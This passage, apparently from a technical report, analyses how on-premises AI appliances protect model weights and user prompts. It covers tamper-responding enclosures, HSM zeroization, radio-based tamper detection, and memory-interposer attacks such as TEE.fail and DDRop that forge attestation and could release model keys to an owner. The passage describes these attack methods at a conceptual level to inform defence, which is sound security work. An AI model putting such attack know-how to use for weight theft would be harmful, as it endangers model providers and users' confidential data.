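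### Hidden from Google, or from the boss?

Many buyers mainly want to keep their data from the AI company. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data-retention policy. An air-gapped appliance largely prevents the AI company from getting the data, unless someone later hands over a drive or a crash dump.

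Employees may worry more about their own employer. In NVIDIA's design, the customer's organisation decides what the system logs and how long it keeps the logs, while the user only supplies prompts. If an employee asks the model how to report a manager for fraud, and the manager's department runs the gateway, the air gap does not protect the employee. The hardware would stop an administrator from reading the prompt in the appliance's memory, but the administrator could read it in the gateway's log.

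Cirrascale could also read prompts if they pass through its management software in readable form. That software can balance load across regions, so a prompt could leave copies in different countries. It can enforce token allowances without access to the text, since the model server can report the number of tokens used.

To prevent the gateway from reading prompts, the user's device would have to check the appliance's attestation and encrypt the prompt directly for the confidential virtual machine. The gateway would then forward ciphertext it could not decrypt. A bank that has to archive its employees' conversations would probably reject this, or archive the conversations on their computers before encryption.

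### How could a user check that the data is gone?

Customers can test for leftover data themselves by typing an unusual phrase, ending the session and searching every log and drive for it. This finds readable copies but misses encrypted ones. They can also send a very long prompt, end the session and send the same prompt again. If the second answer starts much faster, part of the cache has probably survived. If it doesn't, the software may have erased the cache or only stopped reusing it.

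Attestation only identifies the software, so for stronger evidence an auditor has to read its source code, find the part that clears sessions and check that nothing else keeps a copy. On the Gemini appliance, the same approved software can run with saving on or off, so the attestation report also has to cover that setting.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes closest to this, because researchers can inspect its published builds. Apple says that it deletes a user's data after returning the answer and that the servers have no general-purpose logging. Apple controls both the device and the server, so the device can check the server's build automatically, and users don't need to know what attestation is. Automatic checking would be harder for an appliance that users reach through an employer's gateway.

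On 16 September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. Kerner reports that it uses Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs and that each answer comes with an attestation report. A Cohere director said that nobody, including Cohere, can see customer data. But at launch, Cohere had only announced plans to publish the serving software so that auditors could check that it doesn't log or leak data. Until it publishes the software, customers can verify that the approved software is running but have to trust Cohere about what that software keeps. Kerner also could not establish whether the hardware is checked for every request or only at start-up, in which case the report attached to each answer would just repeat the start-up result.

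Even without such an inspection, the owner of a Gemini appliance who doubts that conversations are cleared from memory can restart the machine, which clears the GPUs and destroys the virtual machine's temporary memory key. Restarting every night would keep conversations from staying in memory for more than a day, provided the site can reload the model without outside help. It would not remove anything the software had saved to a drive under a key that survives the restart.

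## How can a machine detect tampering and shut itself down?

Cutting the power removes the decrypted weights from memory, so a server that detects an attack in time could protect the model by switching itself off. Driggers told VentureBeat that the Gemini appliance shuts itself down if someone does anything "against confidential compute". The machine then carries a marker and has to be returned.

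Driggers did not name any sensors or describe the marker, and Cirrascale, Dell and Google do not seem to have published a specification of either. These details matter because a "violation" could be anything from the wrong firmware version to a drill coming through the lid, and equipment that detects wrong firmware won't necessarily detect a drill.

### Four mechanisms that could fit the description

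| Mechanism | What sets it off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the model key after failed attestation | Altered software, firmware or settings | Anything that leaves the measurements unchanged, such as a device on the memory wiring |
| Loss of a GPU's temporary keys | Someone resetting or removing the GPU | Whatever an attacker does while the GPUs keep running |
| Switch under the lid | Someone lifting the lid | Drilled holes, tools pushed through the air vents, a switch that somebody holds down |
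| Tamper-responding enclosure | Penetration from any side, abnormal temperature or voltage | Software flaws, and leakage that an attacker can pick up from outside |

When attestation fails, the machine can keep running, but without the model. To turn off a running machine, its software would have to repeat the check and shut the machine down if the check fails. Google's connected product does something similar when it loses contact with Google, but it can restart without going back to the factory. A GPU reset also interrupts the service and doesn't need a lasting marker. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) notes that servers sometimes have a simple lid switch. The switch could trigger a shutdown and a log entry, but it offers little protection against someone who knows where it is.

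The public evidence suggests that the machine detects tampering through attestation, perhaps with a lid switch. Dell Technologies mentions secure start-up firmware and attestation in its description of Gemini on a newer server, the PowerEdge XE9780. Google Cloud also sells a portable air-gapped appliance that two people can carry and that may run in a tent. It doesn't run Gemini, but it needs physical protection more than a server in a locked room does. Google lists encryption, firewalls and secure boot among its features, but no tamper sensors, which vendors usually advertise when they include them. Driggers's phrase "against confidential compute" also fits this reading, since confidential computing checks software and settings and can't detect drilling.

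### How a hardware security module destroys its keys

Banks and certificate authorities have long used tamper-responding enclosures to protect their most valuable keys. They keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), which uses them on request but never reveals them.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) distinguishes three kinds of physical protection. Tamper evidence, such as a seal, leaves traces that an inspector can find later. Tamper resistance, such as a safe or a block of resin around a circuit board, makes entry slow and difficult. Tamper detection uses sensors to detect an attack as it happens and triggers a response, usually erasing secrets. Resistance alone does not keep an attacker out for long. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture in which Boak said that an expert using brute force could get into even the best safes within minutes.

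NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, the US standard known as FIPS 140-3, sets four levels of security. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* summarises what each adds, and the physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence |
| 3 | Detection and response, typically when someone opens a cover or door |
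| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

A module that Amazon uses for its key-management service reached level 3 under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. According to the documents that Staat and colleagues quote, it has a hard metal case with a removable cover, and a switch inside triggers key erasure. An ordinary server could have something similar, but level 4 requires a different construction.

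IBM (2021) describes a level 4 design in its security policy for the 4769, a cryptographic coprocessor on a plug-in card. A mesh of conductive traces surrounds the electronics, and a controller monitors it for breaks and short circuits. Other sensors measure temperature and voltage. The card destroys its secrets if the controller detects "hard" tampering, but only stays in reset until conditions return to normal if the tampering is "soft".

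| What the controller watches | Destroys the secrets | Only resets the card |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | A break or a short circuit | |
| Temperature | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Above 6.28 V | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V |
| 3.3-volt supply | Above 4.2 V | |
| Battery | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V | |
| Controller's own settings | An attempt to change them | |
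| Host computer | | A reset command |

Each limit blocks a method of attack. Memory keeps its contents longer after losing power when it is cold, and the −38 °C limit is warmer than the −50 °C that Halderman and colleagues used. Abnormal voltages can cause a processor to make errors that an attacker can exploit. A card with a dead battery could not monitor its mesh when unplugged, so it erases its secrets while it still has enough power to do so.

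The most important secrets sit in a dedicated memory chip powered by the battery. On hard tampering, the controller clears this chip in less than a millisecond. This deliberate, immediate erasure of secret keys is called zeroization. The successor card, the 4770, stores other private keys in flash memory, encrypted under a key in the erasable chip (IBM, 2023). After zeroization, the card can never start again, because its start-up code needs the erased secrets.

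The card also loses the private key it used to prove to outsiders that it was genuine and intact. The missing key is a permanent marker of the attack, because an owner who might be able to delete a log entry cannot recreate the key.

An attacker may be able to defeat the mesh by uncovering it, bridging some of its traces with wire and cutting a hole in the bridged part. Some modules measure the mesh's electrical resistance to detect this, but Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bridging a 5-millimetre square in a 100-millimetre mesh changes the resistance by only about 0.25%. Temperature changes can easily hide such a small difference. In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no public account of a successful real-world attack on a modern HSM, though they cite researchers who used needles to get past the tamper protection of two card-payment terminals, which are cheaper devices.

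The 4770's rating is now formally out of date. NIST's *Certificate #4558* gives the card an overall level of 4 under FIPS 140-2, with a sunset date of 21 September 2026, and the card seems to have no FIPS 140-3 certificate yet. FIPS 140-3 keeps the four levels, and the card's mesh works as before.

### Erasing 32 bytes instead of a terabyte

Erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time or energy and makes every encrypted copy of the weights useless, provided nobody has another copy of the key. The controller can erase the key on battery power after an attacker has cut the main supply. Overwriting a terabyte of weights would take more than three minutes on a drive that writes 5 gigabytes per second, and a thief could pull the drive out before it finished.

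However, erasing a key only protects data that is still encrypted. In a running appliance, the weights are also in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, probably as plaintext. An H200 could overwrite its whole memory in about 30 milliseconds, but this requires mains power and working firmware, and an attacker can cut the power first. A good tamper response would therefore use battery power to erase the stored key, signal the GPUs to overwrite their memory, and then cut the power.

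For the same reason, an HSM inside the server would not be enough. It could protect the model key, or the on-site key server that an air-gapped appliance needs, but not the GPUs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection on the AI chips and wherever else confidential data is in plaintext. It leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment and mentions zeroization as one possible response.

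### Can a mesh enclose an eight-GPU server?

An HSM's mesh is hard to scale up because it traps heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate the effect for a processor cooled through a 5-by-5-centimetre layer of heat-conducting resin, 5 millimetres thick. The layer's thermal resistance is its thickness divided by its conductivity and its area:

R = 0.005 m ÷ (1 W/m·K × 0.0025 m²) = 2 K/W

With a thermal resistance of 2 K/W, a processor that may run 60 °C hotter than the air can give off 30 watts. An ordinary heatsink with a fan has a resistance of about 0.1 K/W, which allows 600 watts. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and the server has eight of them. A larger contact area would help but would not be enough on its own. Air ducts or heat pipes would have to pass through the mesh, and each opening would give an attacker a way in. Designers can protect a duct by adding bends, but Götte and Scheuermann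 consider this complex and costly.

Maintenance is the other difficulty. The 4769 has no maintenance mode, and its battery sits on a separate card outside the protected part, where staff can replace it without opening the enclosure. An HSM is small enough to throw away when something inside it fails, but a server with eight GPUs is too expensive for that, and its fans, drives and memory modules will sometimes fail. Someone must either switch off the alarm during repairs, which gives an attacker an opportunity, or send the whole server back even if only a fan has failed.

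### Filling the case with radio waves

Staat and colleagues tried to protect a whole server without a mesh. Two antennas inside the metal case send and receive radio signals, which bounce off everything in it. Opening the lid or inserting a needle changes the reflections. For each frequency, the system compares the current signal strength H with a reference H₀ that it recorded when the machine was known to be intact:

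d = 1 − 2·H·H₀ ÷ (H² + H₀²)

If nothing has changed, d is 0. If the signal has doubled, d is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The system averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

For ten days, a robot lowered a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres into a running Dell PowerEdge 2850 through holes drilled in the lid. The server's processors alternated between idling and full load. The researchers had first recorded 300 readings of normal operation, discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most, and set the threshold just high enough that no normal reading would cause an alarm. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

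These 117 positions were all in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. The needle could enter at 170 points, so even the best result shows detection at only about two thirds of them. More antennas would help, but the method is also weak near the walls, and the underside of the main circuit board is close to one. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data, so the absence of false alarms over those ten days doesn't predict how many would occur in the next year. They also suggest that an attacker could use a plastic needle with a very thin wire, which would disturb the signal less.

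An eight-GPU server would be harder to monitor for tampering than the 2850 because it produces more heat and has stronger fans. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, and reports that this makes detection more reliable when fans are moving.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann propose a way to make even a coarse mesh hard to attack. Their "inertial" HSM rotates the mesh around a stationary computer, so an attacker has to stop the mesh or work on it while it moves. An accelerometer on the mesh measures the centrifugal acceleration:

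a = ω²r

Here ω is the speed of rotation and r is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 centimetres, the acceleration is over 100 times that of gravity (100 g). Halving the mesh's speed cuts the acceleration to a quarter, a drop that even a cheap sensor can detect. People can tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds, so nobody could rotate with the mesh while soldering it. A robot would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 0.005% to keep a tool over the same 5-millimetre spot for ten seconds.

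The design also solves much of the cooling problem. The mesh only has to sweep past every point once per turn, so it can have gaps that let air through to ordinary heatsinks.

The researchers built a prototype from circuit boards and a small drone motor. It ran at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute, but it vibrated and they had to clamp it to a workbench. They raised the speed in steps and compared a car accelerometer's readings with the formula. After correction for the sensor's fixed errors, the two agreed closely, with an error of up to 8% at the very low speed of 95 revolutions per minute. The test showed the sensor can detect braking, but nobody tried to break into the device. The prototype also has a weak spot where the shaft passes through the mesh.

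The spinning mesh has room inside for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are computers the size of a credit card. A rack server is about 48 centimetres wide, so a mesh turning around one would have a radius of at least 24 centimetres, and at the same rotation speed its outer edge would undergo an acceleration of more than 260 g. Engineers could run it more slowly, but it would still be a large rotating machine that didn't fit in a normal rack. Google can't yet order either the spinning mesh or the radio system as a product for its appliance.

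### False alarms and deliberate ones

A sensitive detector sometimes goes off when nobody is attacking. Suppose a company has 1,000 appliances in the field, and each averages one false alarm every ten years. That makes about 100 returned machines a year, probably far more than the number of real attacks. The staff who examine them would come to expect a faulty sensor and could overlook a careful attack.

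IBM's separation of hard and soft tampering reduces the problem, because a warm room interrupts the card without destroying it. Some designs also leave a wide margin. Götte and Scheuermann point out that even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan shook the ground at only about 0.3 g, while their sensor normally measures 100 g. They also suggest keeping a spare module running, so that a module that detects early signs of wear or a weak battery can transfer its secrets to the spare and delete its own copy. A customer could do the same with two appliances, at twice the price.

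If the tamper response works, an owner who triggers it on purpose loses the service and does not get the weights. But an owner with several machines can use some of them to learn what the sensors detect and at what thresholds, then attack the last one more carefully. A return rule makes this harder, because the owner loses a machine with every failed experiment and the vendor can see that something is going on. A disgruntled employee may only want to stop the service. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio system triggers the tamper response, so someone could disable a hospital's model without touching the server.

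The attacker can also try to destroy the erasing circuit before it acts. Götte and Scheuermann mention a large hammer or a gun. The designer has to make that circuit tough enough to finish erasing, or make the protected parts so fragile that they break first.

### Tampering before the alarm is armed

A detector that compares the machine with a reference can detect only changes made after the reference was taken. If an attacker had put an interposer under a memory module before then, the radio system would record the altered server as normal.

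This is a concern for Google's connected product because the customer controls the server until Google's technician arrives. Sensors added at installation would come too late to detect earlier tampering. Attackers can also intercept hardware on its way to a customer. Staat and colleagues cite documents leaked by Edward Snowden that describe the US National Security Agency doing this and leaving almost no trace the recipient could find.

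It is safer to arm the machine at the factory and keep it armed during transport. IBM's temperature limits cover shipping and storage, and a certificate chain links each card's key to IBM's factory. If a card can still sign with that key on arrival, its sensors have not triggered on the way. Keeping a card armed on batteries is easy, but it is harder for larger devices. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a spinning module would use about 10 watts, so a 48-hour delivery would need the equivalent of five to ten laptop batteries. The radio system has to treat any loss of power as tampering, because an attacker could have altered the detector while it was off.

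*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that protects its contents without power. Each time the device starts, it measures physical properties of the enclosure and derives a key from them. If someone drills through the enclosure between starts, the measurements and the key change, so the data stays encrypted. Götte and Scheuermann discuss one such design, which precisely measures a mesh's electrical capacitance. It needs expensive circuitry and can only cover a limited area and height, so it would suit a key-storage module better than a whole server.

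Google ships its portable appliance separately from the hardware keys that unlock its disks. A thief who intercepts only the appliance can't read the disks, but someone could still hide a device inside it before it arrives.

### What the marker and the return add

A marker is only useful if the owner can't remove it. The remote-management controller could keep a log entry, but an administrator may be able to delete it. A blown fuse inside a chip is permanent, and erasing the identity key, as IBM's card does, also prevents anyone from passing the machine off as intact. The vendor also has to control who may clear the marker. Thales' *Tamper Protection* states that a Luna HSM locks after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the module. The marker would be of little use if the owner of a Gemini appliance had that authority.

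An air-gapped machine can't report the violation to Google, so Google learns of it only when the customer calls or returns the machine. By then an attacker may have had access to it for months, so the return helps establish what happened but can't recover stolen weights. An attack that the sensors miss leaves no marker and triggers no return.

Routine inspections would cover that gap better. The International Atomic Energy Agency seals nuclear material with metal caps that have random scratches inside. It records the scratches before use and compares them in a laboratory afterwards. Cirrascale could similarly photograph each server's circuit boards before delivery, then compare the boards with the photographs when it swaps the server for one with a newer model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that such inspections are limited in how thorough they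 can be. They would probably find a missing GPU or a crude device on the memory slots, but they might miss a careful repair.

The return rule gives the vendor a contract term to enforce against a customer who owns the server and would otherwise have no obvious duty to hand it over. If the machine doesn't come back, the vendor could refuse a replacement, end the licence or claim damages, although no terms for the Gemini appliance seem to be public. A bank would take this threat seriously because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but a government that had seized the server could ignore the threat or falsely report that the machine had burned.

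The rule can also conflict with the customer's reasons for buying an appliance. A server that has switched itself off and won't start can't run its normal deletion routine, so any saved conversations leave the building on its drives, presumably encrypted. Google wipes its portable appliances when customers return them, after the data has left the building. A hospital that isn't allowed to let patient records leave would have to agree in advance that it can remove and keep the drives.

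## Can an owner who opens the machine defeat the protection?

The weights in a running appliance sit in memory sealed inside the GPU packages, but a technician can pull the server's main memory modules out of their slots by hand. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All four led to false attestation reports, though none broke a GPU or stole a commercial model. Because an appliance receives the key to its weights based on such a report, a skilled owner could probably get the model without touching the GPUs.

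### From $170,000 to under $200

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored the wires between a processor and its memory modules (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). They couldn't read the data, but the addresses were unencrypted, so they could see which parts of memory a protected program used and in what order. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites that work in putting the price of the equipment at around $170,000. The newer attacks need neither a laboratory nor a large budget, although companies that relied on trusted execution environments (TEEs) often argued that physical attacks required both.

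| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Equipment | Protection attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | A key behind Intel's attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to SGX memory, false AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | An Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
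| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to TDX memory, false TDX attestation |

WireTap and TEE.fail only monitor the memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop also interfere with it. Google's documented server uses DDR5, the newer type of memory module.

#### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploits the repetitions in deterministic encryption to build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their plaintexts. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers needed less than 45 minutes to get a signing key. They used the key to forge attestation reports and demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. One network's test version accepted them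 as a trusted member and gave them a secret that its members share.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, does more with cheaper equipment. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. Then, at the flip of a switch, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to a statement on the researchers' website that The Hacker News (2025) quotes. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the researchers could read and change SGX memory in plaintext and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines.

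Neither attack would have worked directly on the server that Google documents. Both need DDR4 memory, and on Intel processors they targeted SGX rather than TDX.

#### TEE.fail

The WireTap researchers extended the method to DDR5 four weeks later. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), it works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6. The Ritual employee's post describes every Intel processor with TDX since the fourth generation as vulnerable. That almost certainly includes the two in Google's documented server.

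The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system. The interposer can monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the attacker must use the operating system to route the target data through that one. The researchers also had to slow the memory down to suit their second-hand instruments, which a careful observer might notice. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the post and three minutes according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, though the two figures may cover different parts of the work.

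Chuang and colleagues targeted the key used to authenticate a server's attestation reports. When Intel's software signs something with this key, it repeatedly fetches values from a table, and the key's secret digits determine which ones. The values are encrypted in memory, but each has a recognisable ciphertext. By watching the order of the lookups, the researchers recovered the key from a single signature on a fully updated server with Intel's highest trust status. They could then sign a report with any contents, and Intel's standard checking software accepted one whose measurements were nonsense.

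On AMD's processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from a common cryptographic program running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires. The researchers did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Intel's processors handle their attestation keys in main memory, while AMD's processors have a separate security processor for keys.

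#### DDRop

De Meulemeester and colleagues at KU Leuven disclosed the DDRop attack in September 2026 with researchers at ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. The KU Leuven group had also worked on Battering RAM. The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to interfere with DDR5 memory instead of only observing it, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

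The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once, briefly, to insert the board. The rest of the attack happens in software. The board runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice than TEE.fail, which slowed the memory down. The team has published the board's design and the attack code, so an insider could use a device that someone else had built. This makes a bribed technician a more serious threat than before.

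### How a missing write defeats TDX

DDRop causes a memory module to discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The next read of the same address returns the old data, which decrypts correctly because TDX's memory encryption doesn't check whether data is the latest version written.

A lost write does the most damage when it was meant to clear memory. A confidential virtual machine finds its data through tables that translate its addresses into physical memory locations. On an Intel processor, only the TDX module, Intel's trusted software, may change these tables, and it starts by clearing each new one. If that write never reaches memory, the new table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in main memory, including other virtual machines' data and the TDX module's records about them.

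De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. First, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The record that controls debug mode is encrypted under the victim's key, so anything they wrote there decrypted to random noise. But debug mode depends on a single bit, so the noise turned it on half the time. They then copied the victim's memory in plaintext and restored the original record. The victim kept running, and its attestation status didn't change.

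Second, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement (a fingerprint of the software it started with) with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report for the false measurement, so they didn't need to extract a key.

Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode, with its tag on each block of data, stops only the first of these:

| Result on Intel TDX | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity |
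|---|---|---|
| Reading another virtual machine's memory | Works | Blocked |
| Switching another virtual machine into debug mode | Works | Blocked |
| Giving the attacker's own virtual machine a false measurement | Works | Works |

Whether the processor detects a change to a record depends on whose key protects that record. If an attacker changes someone else's record, the tag no longer matches and the processor detects the change. The attacker's own record is encrypted under the key of the attacker's virtual machine, so a change there gets a correct tag.

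DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the attack can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but they claim forged attestation only for Intel processors.

The first result matters most to the appliance's users, because an operator who switched the virtual machine into debug mode could read their prompts and answers in main memory while the system appeared intact. The second is worse for the model provider, and cryptographic integrity does not prevent it.

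### From a false report to the model key

An owner who can forge the evidence that the key server checks can get the weights without finding them in memory. The key server sends the model key to any virtual machine whose evidence matches the provider's policy. Given forged evidence, it will encrypt the key for the owner's own program, which runs outside any protection. The owner can then decrypt the copy of the model that the appliance probably keeps on its drives.

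The provider's policy also requires evidence from the GPUs, but Chuang and colleagues showed that this adds little once the processor's report is false. They tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs inside TDX. With their forged TDX report, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

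This worked because the GPU's evidence does not show which machine will use the GPU. The approved software inside the virtual machine normally checks that, but a forged report does not prove that this software is running. Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chip makers. For NVIDIA, this is true only indirectly, because the researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU, read its memory or forge its signature.

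Nor did they or the DDRop team attack a key server that guards a frontier model. An owner who tried this on a Gemini appliance would face several further obstacles:

- Memory modules don't normally come out of a running server, so the owner has to switch it off to insert the interposer. The model then has to load again. A site with its own key server can do this without outside help, but a provider that holds the key itself will at least see the restart.
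- The owner needs control of the host software, and Google replaces the customer's system with its own at installation. The owner could try to replace it again. TDX reports describe the protected virtual machine and not the host, but Google may check the host by other means.
- The protocol between Gemini's virtual machine and the key server is not public, so the owner would have to work it out.
- The server may have a switch under its lid, though Cirrascale has not described one.

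These obstacles would delay a well-funded owner, who can practise on spare machines, but none depends on a secret as well protected as a cryptographic key. The first obstacle would matter more if the appliance really kept no copy of the model on site, because every restart would then need the provider's cooperation.

Making attestation harder to forge would not be enough, because the same equipment can extract other secrets. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, one of the blockchain networks that WireTap had attacked. Its members keep a shared master key inside SGX. The researchers used the interposer to extract a member's private key directly, which gave them the master key without forging a report with the Intel key they already had. On an appliance, the private key used to receive the model key might be exposed in the same way, if the calculation that uses it leaves a similar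 pattern in memory.

### Why the chip makers call this out of scope

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA say that their confidential computing does not cover such attacks. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws, because it had never promised to stop an attacker with an interposer. It took the same position on TEE.fail, and AMD declined to provide a remedy for that attack for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

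The manufacturers have practical reasons for this. Chuang and colleagues describe the change to deterministic encryption as a way to expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The encryption circuits are part of the chip, and Intel has told the researchers that it can't change them with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. Processors already in use will therefore stay vulnerable. The manufacturers also assume that these servers stand in guarded data centres, where the operator keeps strangers away from the memory slots.

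NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' machines has the most detailed list of exclusions. The design protects against a host administrator who reads a virtual machine's memory, someone who copies weights from a disk, and ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA excludes physical attack, vulnerable software inside the virtual machine, side channels (which leak data through such things as timing), malicious images, prompt logging, and compromised key-release administrators.

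In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail appeared, NVIDIA's engineers still promised protection against devices in the main-memory slots. The reference architecture puts all physical attacks out of scope, which is more accurate but leaves a gap in a product meant for customers' own buildings. NVIDIA's scheme does not allow the platform operator to see the weights, but the operator may well have physical access to the servers.

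Researchers reply that the exclusion does not match how people use the technology. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join with a server that passes attestation, wherever the server is. Many of these applications use TEEs so that users do not have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same argument about clouds, since vendors promote confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. They list people who might get the brief access that DDRop needs, including technicians, contractors, couriers who handle a server before delivery, and police with a legal order.

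Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, defends a more modest purpose for the technology. The Ritual employee's post quotes Glaze as saying that it is a bad idea to stop trusting the host entirely, because no layer of security is perfect. On this view, confidential computing makes it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. A cloud company also has little reason to attack its own machines, since one whistleblower could destroy the business.

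This argument works well for a large cloud but poorly for an appliance. The chip makers did document the limit in advance, and it would be unfair, especially to Intel, to call the attacks a broken promise. But a model provider that puts its weights in a customer's building relies on the hardware in exactly the situation the manufacturers exclude. A hospital may not want to attack its server, but a government that wants a frontier model has a strong motive to do so and no cloud business to lose.

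### Cryptographic integrity and lists of approved chips

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. Providers should use it, because it also protects users' prompts by blocking DDRop's attacks on other virtual machines. But it does not stop the forged measurement, and it probably doesn't stop TEE.fail either, because a tag that reveals changes doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts from an attacker who only reads memory traffic. Google does not seem to have said whether its appliances use this mode.

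Another remedy is to release the key only to particular chips. Every Intel processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the certificate for its attestation key. *TEE Anchor* points out that this binding holds even if an attacker has stolen the attestation key, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. An attacker who extracts the attestation key from a second-hand server can forge any measurement but can't impersonate a different processor.

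Such a list suits appliances well, since the provider knows which machines it has installed. It stops outsiders, and it stops an owner from practising the attack on a spare server and then using that server's key to request the model. It doesn't stop an owner who attacks the appliance itself, because the appliance's processor is on the list. An owner who extracts that processor's key could use any computer to sign false reports that appear to come from the appliance. Adding the GPUs' identifiers to the list doesn't help, because the owner also has those GPUs and can get genuine evidence from them.

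If the provider suspects an attack, it can remove the chip from the list. Intel also offers a factory reset that gives a processor a new identity, after which the provider can reject reports made under the old one. A reset helps after a key theft if the thief no longer has access to the machine, for example when a courier had it for a day, but it doesn't help if the interposer is still in the slot.

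### Proving where a machine stands

Attestation identifies a machine's software but not its location. As the Ritual employee's post explains, Google publishes the start-up firmware of its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks as if it came from a Google data centre. When the post appeared, Google did not sign any statement tying a processor to its buildings, although work on one was reportedly under way.

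In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose to close this gap with a second source of evidence. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that records what the machine started. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM, and the protected virtual machine links its own report to the TPM's. A verifier accepts the machine only if both reports describe the same system. The researchers built a version for TDX on Google Cloud and proved, in a mathematical model, that an attacker can't pass the check by combining reports from different machines.

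*TEE Anchor* leaves out the TPM. Instead, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the processor's identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches. This adds about 5 milliseconds, whereas the TPM takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its report. The time saved hardly matters for a model key that a server requests once at start-up, but the simpler design also has fewer parts to attack and works with processors from several manufacturers. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD has one mainly for cloud companies.

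A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members check a machine's location by visiting it or using other evidence, such as tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. This is slower and more expensive, but the verifier doesn't have to trust a single organisation about where a machine is.

#### When the landlord is the suspect

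All these proofs replace trust in the hardware with trust in whoever guards the building. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because they assume it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the trusted organisation's own machines.

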